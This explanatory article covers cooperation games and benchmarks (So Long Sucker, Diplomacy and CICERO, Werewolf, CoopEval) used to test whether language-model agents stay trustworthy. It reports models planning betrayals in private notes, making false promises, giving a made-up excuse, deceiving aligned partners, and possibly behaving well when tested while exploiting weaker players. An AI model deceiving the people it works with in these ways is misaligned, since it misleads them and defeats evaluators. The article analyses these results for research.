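# Repeated cooperation games as a test of whether AI agents stay trustworthy

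## The games and what they are meant to test

A cooperation game is a simple model of a situation in which two or more parties could help each other but each has a reason not to. Each player chooses between cooperating, which means giving something up to benefit the other, and defecting, which means gaining at the other's expense. The game is a social dilemma if each player gains by defecting but all would do better if all cooperated. Economists, biologists and philosophers have used such games since the 1950s to study when people are trustworthy. More recently, researchers have begun testing AI agents with them, mostly large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) acting on someone's behalf. The benchmark *CoopEval* (2026), for example, tests language-model agents in social dilemmas. Part of the interest is practical, because people who delegate tasks to such agents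 want to know how far they can trust them.

How much an agent's play can show about its trustworthiness depends on the game. Some games consist of one choice, after which the players never meet again. In games with many rounds, the players remember what happened, so a player who gains by betraying another in one round can lose more in later rounds if the other player retaliates.

### The prisoner's dilemma

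Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that hoped to apply game theory to nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker gave it its name and story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* retells. A prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers them the same bargain. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating, because it helps the other robber, and confessing counts as defecting.

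Experimenters usually use points instead of prison terms. In each cell below, the first number is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An easy way to remember these numbers is to imagine that each player starts the round with 1 point, and that cooperating means giving up that point so that the other player receives 2. If both cooperate, each ends with 2 points, and if neither does, each keeps 1. If only one cooperates, the other ends with 3.

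If B cooperates, A gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by a point either way, so A doesn't need to predict what B will do or know what B wants. Game theorists say that defection *dominates* cooperation. B faces the same choice, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 point each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

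The argument assumes that the players care only about points. Someone who would feel wretched after cheating a friend is not playing this game, because the 3 points are worth less to them. The experimenter sets the points for an AI agent, but the agent may not be pursuing them.

### What repetition changes

Flood and Dresher had the game's first players, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play a hundred rounds, and the two often cooperated. When John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, heard the results, he remarked that rational play over many rounds can differ from rational play in a single round.

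To see why, suppose that after every round there is a fixed chance, written δ, that another round follows. This is the continuation probability, and the game then lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds on average. With δ = 0.8 the average is five rounds, though any particular game may stop after one or run to twenty. (One can also read δ as a discount on later payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the choice makes little mathematical difference.)

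Suppose also that B follows a strategy called grim trigger, in which B cooperates until A defects once and then defects in every later round. What should A do?

If A cooperates throughout, A collects 2 points in every round that takes place. The second round happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected total is

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1−δ).

If A defects at once, A gets 3 in the first round. B then defects in every later round whatever A does, and A's best reply is to go on defecting as well, for 1 point a round instead of 0. The expected total is

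3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1−δ).

Cooperation is worth at least as much as defection when 2/(1−δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1−δ). Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperating totals 10 points and defecting 7. At δ = 0.5, both total 4. At δ = 0.2, where a second round is unlikely, cooperating totals 2.5 and defecting 3.25, so A does better by defecting.

The same result follows without the algebra. By defecting, A gains one point now but loses one in every later round. Defecting therefore brings A no net gain on average if the expected number of later rounds is at least one, which is true when δ is at least 1/2.

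A does not gain by defecting later either. The chance of another round is always δ, so A faces the same choice in round ten as in round one, and if defecting does not raise A's expected score at the start, it will not do so later. B also has reason to carry out the threat, because once A has defected and both players expect only defection, B loses a point by cooperating. Two players who both use grim trigger are therefore in equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2, even if each cares only about their own score.

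The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs in this table. If the lone defector received 4 points instead of 3, the threshold would rise to two thirds. Human players do respond to the prospect of further rounds. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared how people played prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random with how they played ones of fixed length, and found that the chance of meeting again significantly reduced opportunistic play.

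### When the players know the last round

All of this depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. Suppose instead that both know the game has exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, their choices can't affect any later round, so they face the payoffs in the one-round table and both defect. In the ninth, they know that both will defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so cooperating can't earn a reward and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it implies that two rational players will defect in all ten rounds.

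The argument works even without a known last round, as long as both players know some upper limit on the number of rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper who cannot make more than one sale a second and will not live a thousand years. He and his customer therefore know a limit on their future dealings, and by backward induction they should start cheating each other today. Hardly anyone finds that believable, and the problem is how much the players have to know. They would have to work out the exact point at which their future dealings stop being worth protecting. Each would also have to be sure that the other had worked it out, sure that the other was sure, and so on.

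People do not play as backward induction predicts. In long games of fixed length, they play much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. This need not be a mistake. If A thinks there is even a slight chance that B will reciprocate, A can do better by cooperating for most of the game. Backward induction also requires A to keep believing that B always defects, even after nine rounds of unbroken cooperation. Still, the rule for ending the game strongly affects players' incentives. A game announced as five rounds long poses a different problem from one that continues after each round with probability δ = 0.8, even if both happen to last five rounds.

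### The folk theorem

Grim trigger shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but this does not imply that rational players who expect to meet again will cooperate.

The general result is called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it. The theorem is that if the players give enough weight to the future, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves against a partner set on hurting them. In the table above, that minimum is 1 point a round, because a player who always defects never gets less. The threat of falling back to 1 point a round keeps the players to whatever pattern they settle on.

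One such pattern is steady cooperation, and another is cooperation in half the rounds and defection in the rest. The pattern can also be lopsided. Suppose A defects in every fourth round while B always cooperates. A averages 2.25 points and B averages 1.5, which B may accept because the alternative is an average of 1. A count of moves would show cooperation in seven of every eight choices, even though A regularly exploits B.

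Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. A player who cooperates against a partner who always defects gets 0 instead of 1 and does not change later rounds. A pair of agents that defects a hundred times in a row may therefore be reasoning just as well as a pair that cooperates a hundred times, even though it is in a worse equilibrium.

So the theory leaves a great deal open. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, who proved versions of the theorem, called it "somewhat disappointing" for failing to make sharp predictions. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2007), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran laboratory experiments to see what people do where the theory doesn't settle the outcome. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it declined as the players gained experience. Where it could be, it sometimes grew and sometimes did not, so passing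 the threshold did not ensure lasting cooperation among human players. The version published later concludes that cooperation has to be a possible equilibrium to arise with experience. Their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pools the data from many such experiments and likewise finds cooperation more likely where an equilibrium can support it.

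### Axelrod's tournaments

Much of the later interest in repeated games goes back to a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The winner was the simplest entry, tit for tat, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit for tat also won Axelrod's second tournament, which had sixty-three entries whose authors had all seen the results of the first.

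Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It is *nice*, meaning it never defects first. It is *retaliatory*, so a partner cannot gain from exploiting it for long. It is *forgiving*, because it returns to cooperation as soon as its partner does. It is also *clear*, so a partner can work out what it is doing. Niceness mattered a good deal in the first tournament, where the eight nice programs took the top eight places. Tit for tat can never outscore the partner it is playing against, but it won on total score by reaching mutual cooperation with many different partners.

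In direct reciprocity, a player treats a partner as that partner has treated them. Tit for tat is the simplest form. In the table above, it supports cooperation at the same threshold as grim trigger, δ ≥ 1/2. A player who defects against it every other round collects 3, 0, 3, 0 and averages 1.5 in a long game, less than the 2 from steady cooperation. Under grim trigger, one defection ends cooperation permanently, while under tit for tat the defector can restore it by cooperating again. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then take turns punishing each other, and both fall to an average of 1.5.

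Later work has partly undermined the lesson that nice and forgiving strategies win. No strategy does best against every field of opponents, and part of tit for tat's success seems to have come from how Axelrod set up his tournament. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later analysis that divided the programs from the first tournament into groups and had the group winners play a final. The programs that had originally finished second and sixth did considerably better than tit for tat. In the mid-2000s, other researchers staged new tournaments for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, and tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty in the one most like his own.

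Adaptive Pavlov, one of the two top programs in that contest, played tit for tat for six rounds, used its partner's replies to guess which known strategy it was facing, and then switched to whatever would score best against that strategy. Nobody could have told it from tit for tat by its moves in those six rounds, but its author had written down the plan and anyone could read it. A language model's way of playing is not set out in a few lines of code, so researchers have to infer it largely from what the model does.

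### Two games that people call one-shot

Repeated games are usually contrasted with one-shot games, but people use "one-shot" in two rather different senses. In the strict sense, both players make a single decision, receive their points, and never meet again, so neither can respond to the other's earlier conduct or respond to this decision in a later round.

The board game Diplomacy lasts many turns, but it is also one-shot in a loose sense, since a group plays it once and somebody wins. The players command rival powers in Europe before the First World War. They need allies to succeed, they negotiate before every move, and no rule makes them keep their promises. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), which analyses how language models talk when they play the deception game Werewolf, cites earlier research on the conversations that precede betrayals between human Diplomacy players. It also cites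 CICERO, a system that Meta built to play Diplomacy. *Single-winner betrayal games* is a better name for games of this sort than "one-shot games".

The difference matters because a single-winner game has some of the features that let repetition sustain cooperation. A player who betrays an ally on the third turn may be punished on the fourth, and the other players will have noticed. But allies cannot share the prize. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players can finish with high scores, and neither has to beat the other. Where only one player can win, every alliance has to end before the game does, and a late enough betrayal will go unpunished. A single-winner game also gives an observer far more to examine than a single decision does, including what the players promised and when they broke their word.

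### Trustworthy or merely strategic

Another simple game, the trust game, helps to distinguish trustworthiness from cooperation. Player One has some money, say 10 units, and may send it to player Two. The sum triples, so Two receives 30. Two may then send back 20, which leaves both better off, or keep everything. Two's choice differs from One's because Two already has the money and One can do nothing about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only One's move counts as trusting, though Two's cooperation might show that she is worthy of that trust.

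An agent is trustworthy if it would not betray those who rely on it, even when it could gain from doing so and go unpunished. This includes what it would do in situations that have not come up, so a record of consistent cooperation is evidence of trustworthiness but not proof. A trustworthy agent can still stop cooperating with a partner who has cheated, because that is not a betrayal.

Strategic cooperation is cooperation that an agent chooses because it expects to benefit, and it ends when the agent no longer expects to. A customer who tips well at the local restaurant but badly in a distant town is cooperating strategically. This isn't disreputable, and much ordinary commerce probably depends on it. But strategic cooperation is only as reliable as the incentives behind it, and someone who gives an agent a task it can botch or exploit unseen is relying on the agent to cooperate even without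 those incentives.

Each kind of game leaves some doubt about whether an agent is trustworthy. A single decision seems to be the harder test because it removes the strategic reason to cooperate, but an agent may defect because it recognises the prisoner's dilemma and gives the textbook answer. In a single-winner game, breaking an alliance may simply be competent play. In a repeated game, an agent can build a long record of cooperating, but once δ passes one half, an agent that cares only about its own score also has reason to cooperate.

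## Games played once in which betrayal wins

The case for single-winner betrayal games is based on their last turns, when an agent can gain by betraying an ally and nobody has time to retaliate. An agent that keeps its word only because it fears the consequences has no reason to keep it then, so this is where an agent inclined to bad faith would probably show it.

An experimenter can compare an agent's promises with its moves, and can also give a language model a private channel for notes that the other players never see. If the agent proposes an alliance in public while its notes contain a plan to attack that partner, the experimenter has evidence that the agent meant to break the promise when it made it, which the broken promise alone would not show.

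### So Long Sucker

John Nash and three other game theorists invented So Long Sucker in the 1950s. *So Long Sucker* (Hausner, Nash and colleagues, 1964) sets out the rules. Four players each start with seven chips of their own colour. On their turn, players put a chip on the table or on top of an existing pile. When two chips of the same colour land on a pile one after the other, the player of that colour captures the pile, removes one of its chips from the game, keeps the rest and moves next. Players can use, destroy or give away captured chips of other colours. If there is no capture, the player who has just moved usually chooses who goes next. A player who has to move but has no chips is out, unless somebody donates one. The last player left wins, even with no chips.

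Players therefore depend on one another for turns and for rescue. They may make any agreement, but "the rules provide no penalty for failure to live up to an agreement".

In January 2026 a developer who posts online as lout332 had four language models play the game: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The developer published the results on the project's website, without peer review, as *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*. The 162 games included 15,736 decisions. Each player had three chips in the short games and five or seven in the longer ones. The models could send public messages in only some of the games. They could also write private notes.

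The study's best-known figure is the 107 cases in which a model's private notes contradicted its public statements. In one, Gemini wrote privately, "I should ally with Blue to eliminate Yellow, then betray Blue." In public it invited Yellow to cooperate and suggested that they could both win, which the rules make impossible. If the notes reflect what the model was doing, it planned the deception.

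The total needs some correction, though. Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, a summary of the results on the same website, attributes 41 of the contradictions to Gemini, 38 to Kimi, 19 to Qwen and 9 to GPT-OSS. But GPT-OSS never wrote a private note, so its public statements had nothing to contradict. lout332 concludes from the missing notes that GPT-OSS is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is, rather than a liar, who knows the truth and misrepresents it. But writing notes was optional, so their absence doesn't show whether the model had a plan.

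The study's main claim is that deception works better in longer games. According to lout332, GPT-OSS won 67% of short games and 10% of long ones, while Gemini won 9% of short games and 90% of long ones. Apart Research's full breakdown is rather different.

| Share of games won | 3 chips, silent | 3 chips, talking | 7 chips, silent | 7 chips, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70% | 90% |
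| **GPT-OSS** | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20% | 10% |
| **Kimi** | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10% | 0% |
| **Qwen** | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |

The headline compares short games without messages to long games with them. Even without messages, Gemini's win rate rose from 9.3% in short games to 70% in long ones, so most of the reversal must have a cause other than persuasion, perhaps better planning over a longer game. Messages did seem to help Gemini, by 20 to 26 percentage points at either length. But the percentages are consistent with only ten games in each of the seven-chip versions, in which case the difference between 70% and 90% is two wins.

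### The alliance bank

Gemini's tricks included what it called an "alliance bank". It offered to keep another player's chips safe, promised to return them, and then announced that the bank had closed. lout332 claims that Gemini never technically lied and instead misled its partners by omission and framing. That claim is generous, because a promise to return the chips is deceptive if the agent never means to keep it.

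Gemini dropped the trick when four copies of it played one another. Over sixteen games they never mentioned an alliance bank, which came up 23 times in games against other models. They mentioned "rotation", a scheme for taking turns fairly, 377 times, compared with 12 against other models. lout332 infers that Gemini cooperates with players it expects to reciprocate and exploits weaker ones. If so, a model might behave well when capable evaluators test it and then manipulate less capable users.

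The change is large enough to take seriously, but other explanations also fit. The bank works only if somebody hands over chips, and a copy of Gemini may be harder to persuade than Kimi. Four copies of one model are also likely to make similar proposals and accept them. Each copy won about a quarter of the games, which lout332 cites as a further sign of cooperation, but four identical players would do that however badly they treated one another. The rotation also can't have lasted, because every game ended with one winner.

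Readers doubted that the models played well. In the comments on *So Long Sucker*, a forum post about the study, one reader reported that Kimi kept misstating who held which chips and announced eliminations that had not happened. lout332 agreed that Kimi had trouble keeping track of the game. Players in the online discussion *Which AI Lies Best?* also found bugs in the public version and saw models congratulate each other on captures that nobody had made. Beating opponents that make these mistakes is weak evidence that a model is good at manipulation.

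Such confusion also makes deception harder to count, because a false statement from a model that has lost track of the board is a mistake, not a lie. lout332 counted 237 "gaslighting phrases" from Gemini by adding up its uses of "look at the board", "obviously", "as promised" and "you're hallucinating". Some of these may have been true, since the models Gemini accused of hallucinating may have been doing so.

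### Human opponents

Between 19 January and 19 February 2026, anyone could play the game online against three models. lout332 reported the results in a self-published follow-up, also titled *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*. People won 535 of 605 completed games, or 88.4%. Four equally good players would each win a quarter. Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7%. lout332 concludes that AI deception works on other AIs but not yet on humans.

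The follow-up offers a simpler explanation, which is that people won mainly because the models weakened one another while the human waited. lout332 considers this more important than people's skill at spotting lies. When a model captured a pile and had to destroy a chip, it chose another model's chip 86% of the time. Two of its three opponents were models, so choosing among opponents at random would give about 67%. People also had little chance to see through the alliance bank, because it came up only seven times. lout332 contrasts Gemini's 3.7% win rate with the 70% it had against other models, but the 70% comes from the long silent games.

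Only about a tenth of the 6,047 sessions ended in a completed game, and people may have quit when they were losing. lout332 rejects this explanation because the human had already been eliminated in only 20 of the 2,900 sessions in which someone played at least one turn and then left. That count doesn't rule this out, since nearly all of these people left before anyone had been eliminated, and a player can be in serious trouble well before that. Still, players would have had to quit a great many losing games to turn an ordinary result into 88%.

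### Diplomacy

Researchers were studying betrayal in Diplomacy well before these experiments. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and the first to hold 18 of its 34 supply centres wins. The players negotiate, then all reveal their orders at once. An attack usually needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player, so a false promise of help can ruin a campaign.

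Meta's CICERO, published in 2022, combined a language model with a planning system. Its developers tried to make it honest by training it on truthful messages and getting its messages to match its planned moves. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined its game transcripts and concluded that the attempt had failed. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO can't have just changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before it made the promise. In another game, after being offline for ten minutes, CICERO told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

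Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO, gives a more favourable account in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). He says that CICERO generally didn't lie about its plans. When it was going to attack an ally, it generated honest messages about the attack, but a filter rejected them all because sending them would have hurt its position, so CICERO sent nothing. Later it often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time, and the ally often forgave it.

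Zijlstra says "generally", which allows for the cases that Park and colleagues found, so both accounts may be true. But even by his account, CICERO misled people. Its silence kept an ally unprepared, and its apology gave a false reason for the silence. A rule that messages must match planned moves doesn't cover either.

CICERO's victories are also poor evidence of how well it deceived. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) covers 24 games between CICERO and human players. CICERO finished with more supply centres on average, but its advantage came more from strategy than from communication.

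### Changing what counts as success

Standard Diplomacy is zero-sum. Players can cooperate for a while, but only at someone else's expense, so there is no meaningful measure of how well all seven did together. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the scoring to make their collective performance measurable.

They made three changes. Players earn points each winter equal to the number of supply centres they hold minus the number of their military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years instead of when somebody reaches 18 centres. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible, and there is no winner. Keeping fewer units now earns a player more points but also makes them easier to attack.

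These rules let Mukobi and colleagues measure how well the whole group did. They multiplied the seven players' average points per year together, so even one player doing badly lowers the result. They also measured how vulnerable a peaceful group was by adding agents that tried to take advantage of the others. An agent may be good at reaching agreements but bad at protecting itself from those who break them, and the standard game doesn't measure the two abilities separately.

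They also proved, for a simplified map with at least six players, that disarming together can be an equilibrium. The players disarm in an agreed year, and if anyone breaks the agreement, the others seize that player's centres. Everyone does better if they disarm earlier. The proof has an exception for disarming two years before the end, because a cheat may then have time to seize undefended centres while the others no longer have time to retaliate. A late enough betrayal can therefore benefit the cheat even in a game without a winner.

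Language models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, mostly disarmed and earned high scores together, but hostile agents could exploit them easily. Mukobi and colleagues also had models play standard Diplomacy, where the models took far more supply centres from one another. Much of the aggression in standard Diplomacy therefore seems to come from its scoring, though an experimenter who saw only that game might wrongly attribute the aggression to the models.

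By 2025, language models could play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked the promises that four of them made while playing France in eight games each. One AI judge picked out the promises, and another compared them with the orders that followed. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. The models broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units.

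Some of these broken promises may not have been betrayals. The judge also counted failures to act as broken promises, and the models often made mistakes in support orders, so a model may have tried to help but written an order that the game rejected. The judging was also imperfect. In a check on 50 messages, judges agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance.

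Duffy and colleagues also found a possible sign of restraint. OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2 when players couldn't send messages, but when they could, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the researchers' earlier suspicion that strong alliances might make a model reluctant to take territory from its allies. If o3 was giving up points for its allies, that would be better evidence of trustworthiness than most results from these games. But o3 might just be better at moving armies than at negotiating.

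### Hidden-role games

The rules of Werewolf, and of the very similar Mafia, more or less require some players to lie. A few players belong to a team of killers. The others don't know who the killers are, and everyone debates whom to vote out, so a killer who admits to being one when asked loses.

*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) introduces a game of this kind in which the players must escape from a locked house while one of them tries to murder the rest. More advanced models were more effective killers in 18 of 24 comparisons, seemingly because they were more persuasive in the discussions after a murder rather than because they acted differently. This is fairly direct evidence that the models can deceive, but it doesn't show that they would deceive anyone without being assigned the role of murderer.

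More recent work tries to separate the skills involved. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how an accusation changes an observing model's beliefs about both the accuser and the accused, which game results don't show. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a jester, who wins by getting voted out. Noticing suspicious behavior is then not enough, because the jester wants to look suspicious. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves the deception into a three-dimensional world, where agents can mislead one another through actions as well as words.

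A player's secret role is a poor guide to whether a particular statement is a lie, because werewolves often tell the truth and innocent players make false accusations by mistake. *Tells of a Lying Machine* includes this warning about its own data. It also has no human games for comparison, so the patterns it finds in werewolves' speech may not be peculiar to language models. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) addresses the lack of a human baseline by matching its game's rules and conversation timing to those of human Mafia games.

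### Bad faith or good play

The main objection to all these games is that an agent that betrays its allies may only be playing well. People don't call a poker player dishonest for bluffing, because the other players have agreed to a game in which people bluff. Similarly, an agent asked to win So Long Sucker would be failing at its task if it refused ever to end an alliance.

When betrayal is the only way to win under the rules, a betrayal by itself doesn't show bad faith. These games can still measure an agent's capacity to deceive, meaning what it can do when a situation calls for deception. That capacity matters because a person with bad intentions could ask for the same skills outside a game. A disposition to deceive, by contrast, is a tendency to do it when nobody has asked and nothing in the task requires it. *Scheming Ability In Llm-to-llm Strategic Interactions* (2026) separates capacity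 from disposition by testing models with and without explicit instructions to scheme.

Betrayal games can also show how an agent chooses to betray, because ending an alliance doesn't always require a lie. One reader of the So Long Sucker study suggested that a player could offer open bargains, such as "If you do A, I'll betray you with probability X". Another pointed out that a player can avoid making commitments and appeal to the other players' interests. A player can also stay silent before attacking, as CICERO did, though this is less candid. If an agent makes a false promise when one of these options would have worked equally well, the rules of the game do little to excuse it.

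This test works only if the experimenter knows that the honest option was as good as lying, and lout332's study doesn't establish that. Against weak opponents, lying may win more often. The reader who suggested open bargains thought that skilled players might learn to tell the truth early and believe nobody near the end. If better models then lied less, it would be hard to tell whether they were more honest or had only learned that lying no longer worked.

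There is also some evidence that temptation is not the only cause of deception. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the planned deception in earlier experiments came from the agents or from how the tests were designed. They placed GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation with instructions that never mentioned deception or strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals still deceived in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competing agents. These figures don't count information the agents withheld, so competing agents may have been less open than their figure suggests. But if agents deceive partners who share their goals, tests that use only games in which betrayal wins will miss some deception.

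An observer learns more about an agent when it keeps a promise and loses the game than when it breaks the promise, because the rules give it no reason to keep its word. The observer would first have to check that the agent had noticed it could win by breaking the promise.

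## How the prospect of further rounds changes behaviour

An agent that only maximises its own points should defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, but it has a reason to cooperate if it will probably meet the same partner again. A simple test of whether language models behave this way is to have the same models play the same game with and without the prospect of further rounds. *CoopEval* makes this comparison in four games and also tests three other arrangements that can give such an agent a reason to cooperate.

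### Six players and four games

The six players are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a fairly small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash, which counts twice because it played once with reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering) and once without. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since. Each player had instructions to maximise its own total points. The moves had neutral labels, such as A0 and A1, to make the models less likely to recognise a famous game and repeat the textbook answer. Every combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

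One of the games is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, in which each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. The other three games are less familiar.

- In the public goods game, three players each hold 1 point and decide whether to put it in a common pot. The pot grows by half and all three share it equally, so a player who contributes a point gets only half a point back from it.
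- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. If not, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting a high price by 1 therefore pays, and two sellers who reason this way end up at 2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand more money to a partner who will quadruple it. The partner decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the proceeds or keep them.

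To compare games with different payoffs, the researchers converted all payoffs to one scale. A score of 0 is what a player earns if everyone defects, and 1 is what a player earns if everyone cooperates. An average of 1.77 points in the prisoner's dilemma becomes 0.77. In that game and the public goods game, the average score over all players also equals the share of cooperative choices. A single model can score below 0 if others exploit it.

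This scale doesn't suit the trust game well. Once the investor hands over the money, the pair earns 20 points in total whether the partner shares or keeps everything. The average score therefore measures how often investors invested, and would be just as high if every partner had cheated them. An investor who keeps losing money would presumably stop investing, so a high score in a long game is still indirect evidence that partners shared.

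### A single round

With only one round, the six players averaged 0.072, barely above the value for universal defection. The recent models almost always defected, and in many cases defected every time.

GPT-4o, the oldest of the models, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point in roughly 80% of cases. Its cooperation was not clearly a sign of goodwill, because the researchers found cases in which it worked out that one move was better whatever anyone else did, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

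*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. Tewolde, one of *CoopEval*'s lead authors, cites this finding in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. *CoopEval* complicates the link between reasoning and defection, because Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning and the Qwen model, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. The researchers speculate that this may be because developers now train nearly all models on text written by reasoning models.

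A simpler explanation is that all six players had instructions to maximise their own points, and defecting does that in a single round. A model doesn't need to reason at length to follow such an instruction. Reasoning might still matter when the instructions leave the goal open. The Qwen model also had instructions to think step by step before choosing, so only Gemini 3 Flash answered without writing out any reasoning.

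### An uncertain number of rounds

In the repeated version, the same players met in each round. The prompt gave an 80% chance of another round after each one (δ = 0.8) and listed what every player had done in the last three rounds.

Three rounds of memory are enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gains 1 point immediately. If the partner punishes this for the next three rounds, the defector loses 1 point in each round that takes place. The chances of those rounds taking place are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, so the expected loss is about 1.95 points. This is more than the defector gained, even if the partner stops punishing as soon as they no longer remember the defection.

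Repetition raised the average score from 0.072 to 0.587. The next table shows the scores by game, with each game's payoffs converted to the 0-to-1 scale, and includes the other arrangements discussed below.

| Average score | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single round** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
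| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| **Reputation, wider record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The average was 0.587, but the games differed widely. Repetition nearly closed the gap in the trust game and closed most of it in the prisoner's dilemma, but closed only about a third of it in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. In the public goods game, a player who stops contributing to punish one cheat also hurts the third player, who may have done nothing wrong. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before anyone had given them a reason to. They apparently failed to see, or to act on, the value of cooperating from the start.

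The prompt also helped the models by stating that the other players would see each move in later rounds and that this "may influence their decisions". This is most of the argument for cooperating in a repeated game, so the jump from 0.072 to 0.587 shows that models can use the argument when the prompt supplies it. The jump is weaker evidence that they would notice the argument themselves during an ordinary task.

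The scoring also gives more weight to early rounds. Letting games end at random would have made the results noisy, so the researchers ran a fixed 15 rounds and weighted each round by the chance that a randomly ending game would reach it. The first five rounds make up more than two thirds of the score, so a group that starts badly and then settles into cooperation gets little credit for the later rounds.

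### The reasons the models gave

The researchers used GPT-5.2 to sort the models' written reasoning into fifteen kinds of justification, such as fairness, reciprocity and self-interest. A single decision could have several. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning is missing from this analysis because it wrote no reasoning to sort.

Under every arrangement, the models most often gave self-interest as a reason for cooperating or tried to work out what a rational opponent would do. In repeated games, they also often wrote about influencing the other player's later moves or whether they could trust that player. They mentioned reciprocity only occasionally, mostly in responses from Claude and from Gemini with reasoning, and hardly ever mentioned reducing inequality or following social norms. In single-round games, only a few responses, all from Gemini, argued from trust or the common good.

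This looks like strategic cooperation, and the models' explanations described it that way. But the instructions told the models to maximise their own points, so self-interested explanations are to be expected from any model that followed them. A model's written reasoning may also omit what determined its choice. In addition, GPT-5.2, which did the sorting, was one of the players.

### When better-scoring models spread

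*CoopEval* also simulates what might happen if people gradually switched to the agents that earned the most. It starts with equal numbers of each model, and at every step the models that score well against the current mix become more common. Over a thousand steps, the average score in the repeated games rises from 0.587 to 0.992.

In the simulation, each model keeps the behaviour recorded in the experiment, and only the mix of models changes. In the repeated public goods game, for example, the average rises from 0.33 to 0.99 because some models cooperated well with one another from the start, and they earn more as the models that didn't cooperate with them disappear. The lower figure describes a group in which every tested model is equally common, and the higher one describes a group that the simulation has filtered by score, so neither is a better measure of how "language models" behave.

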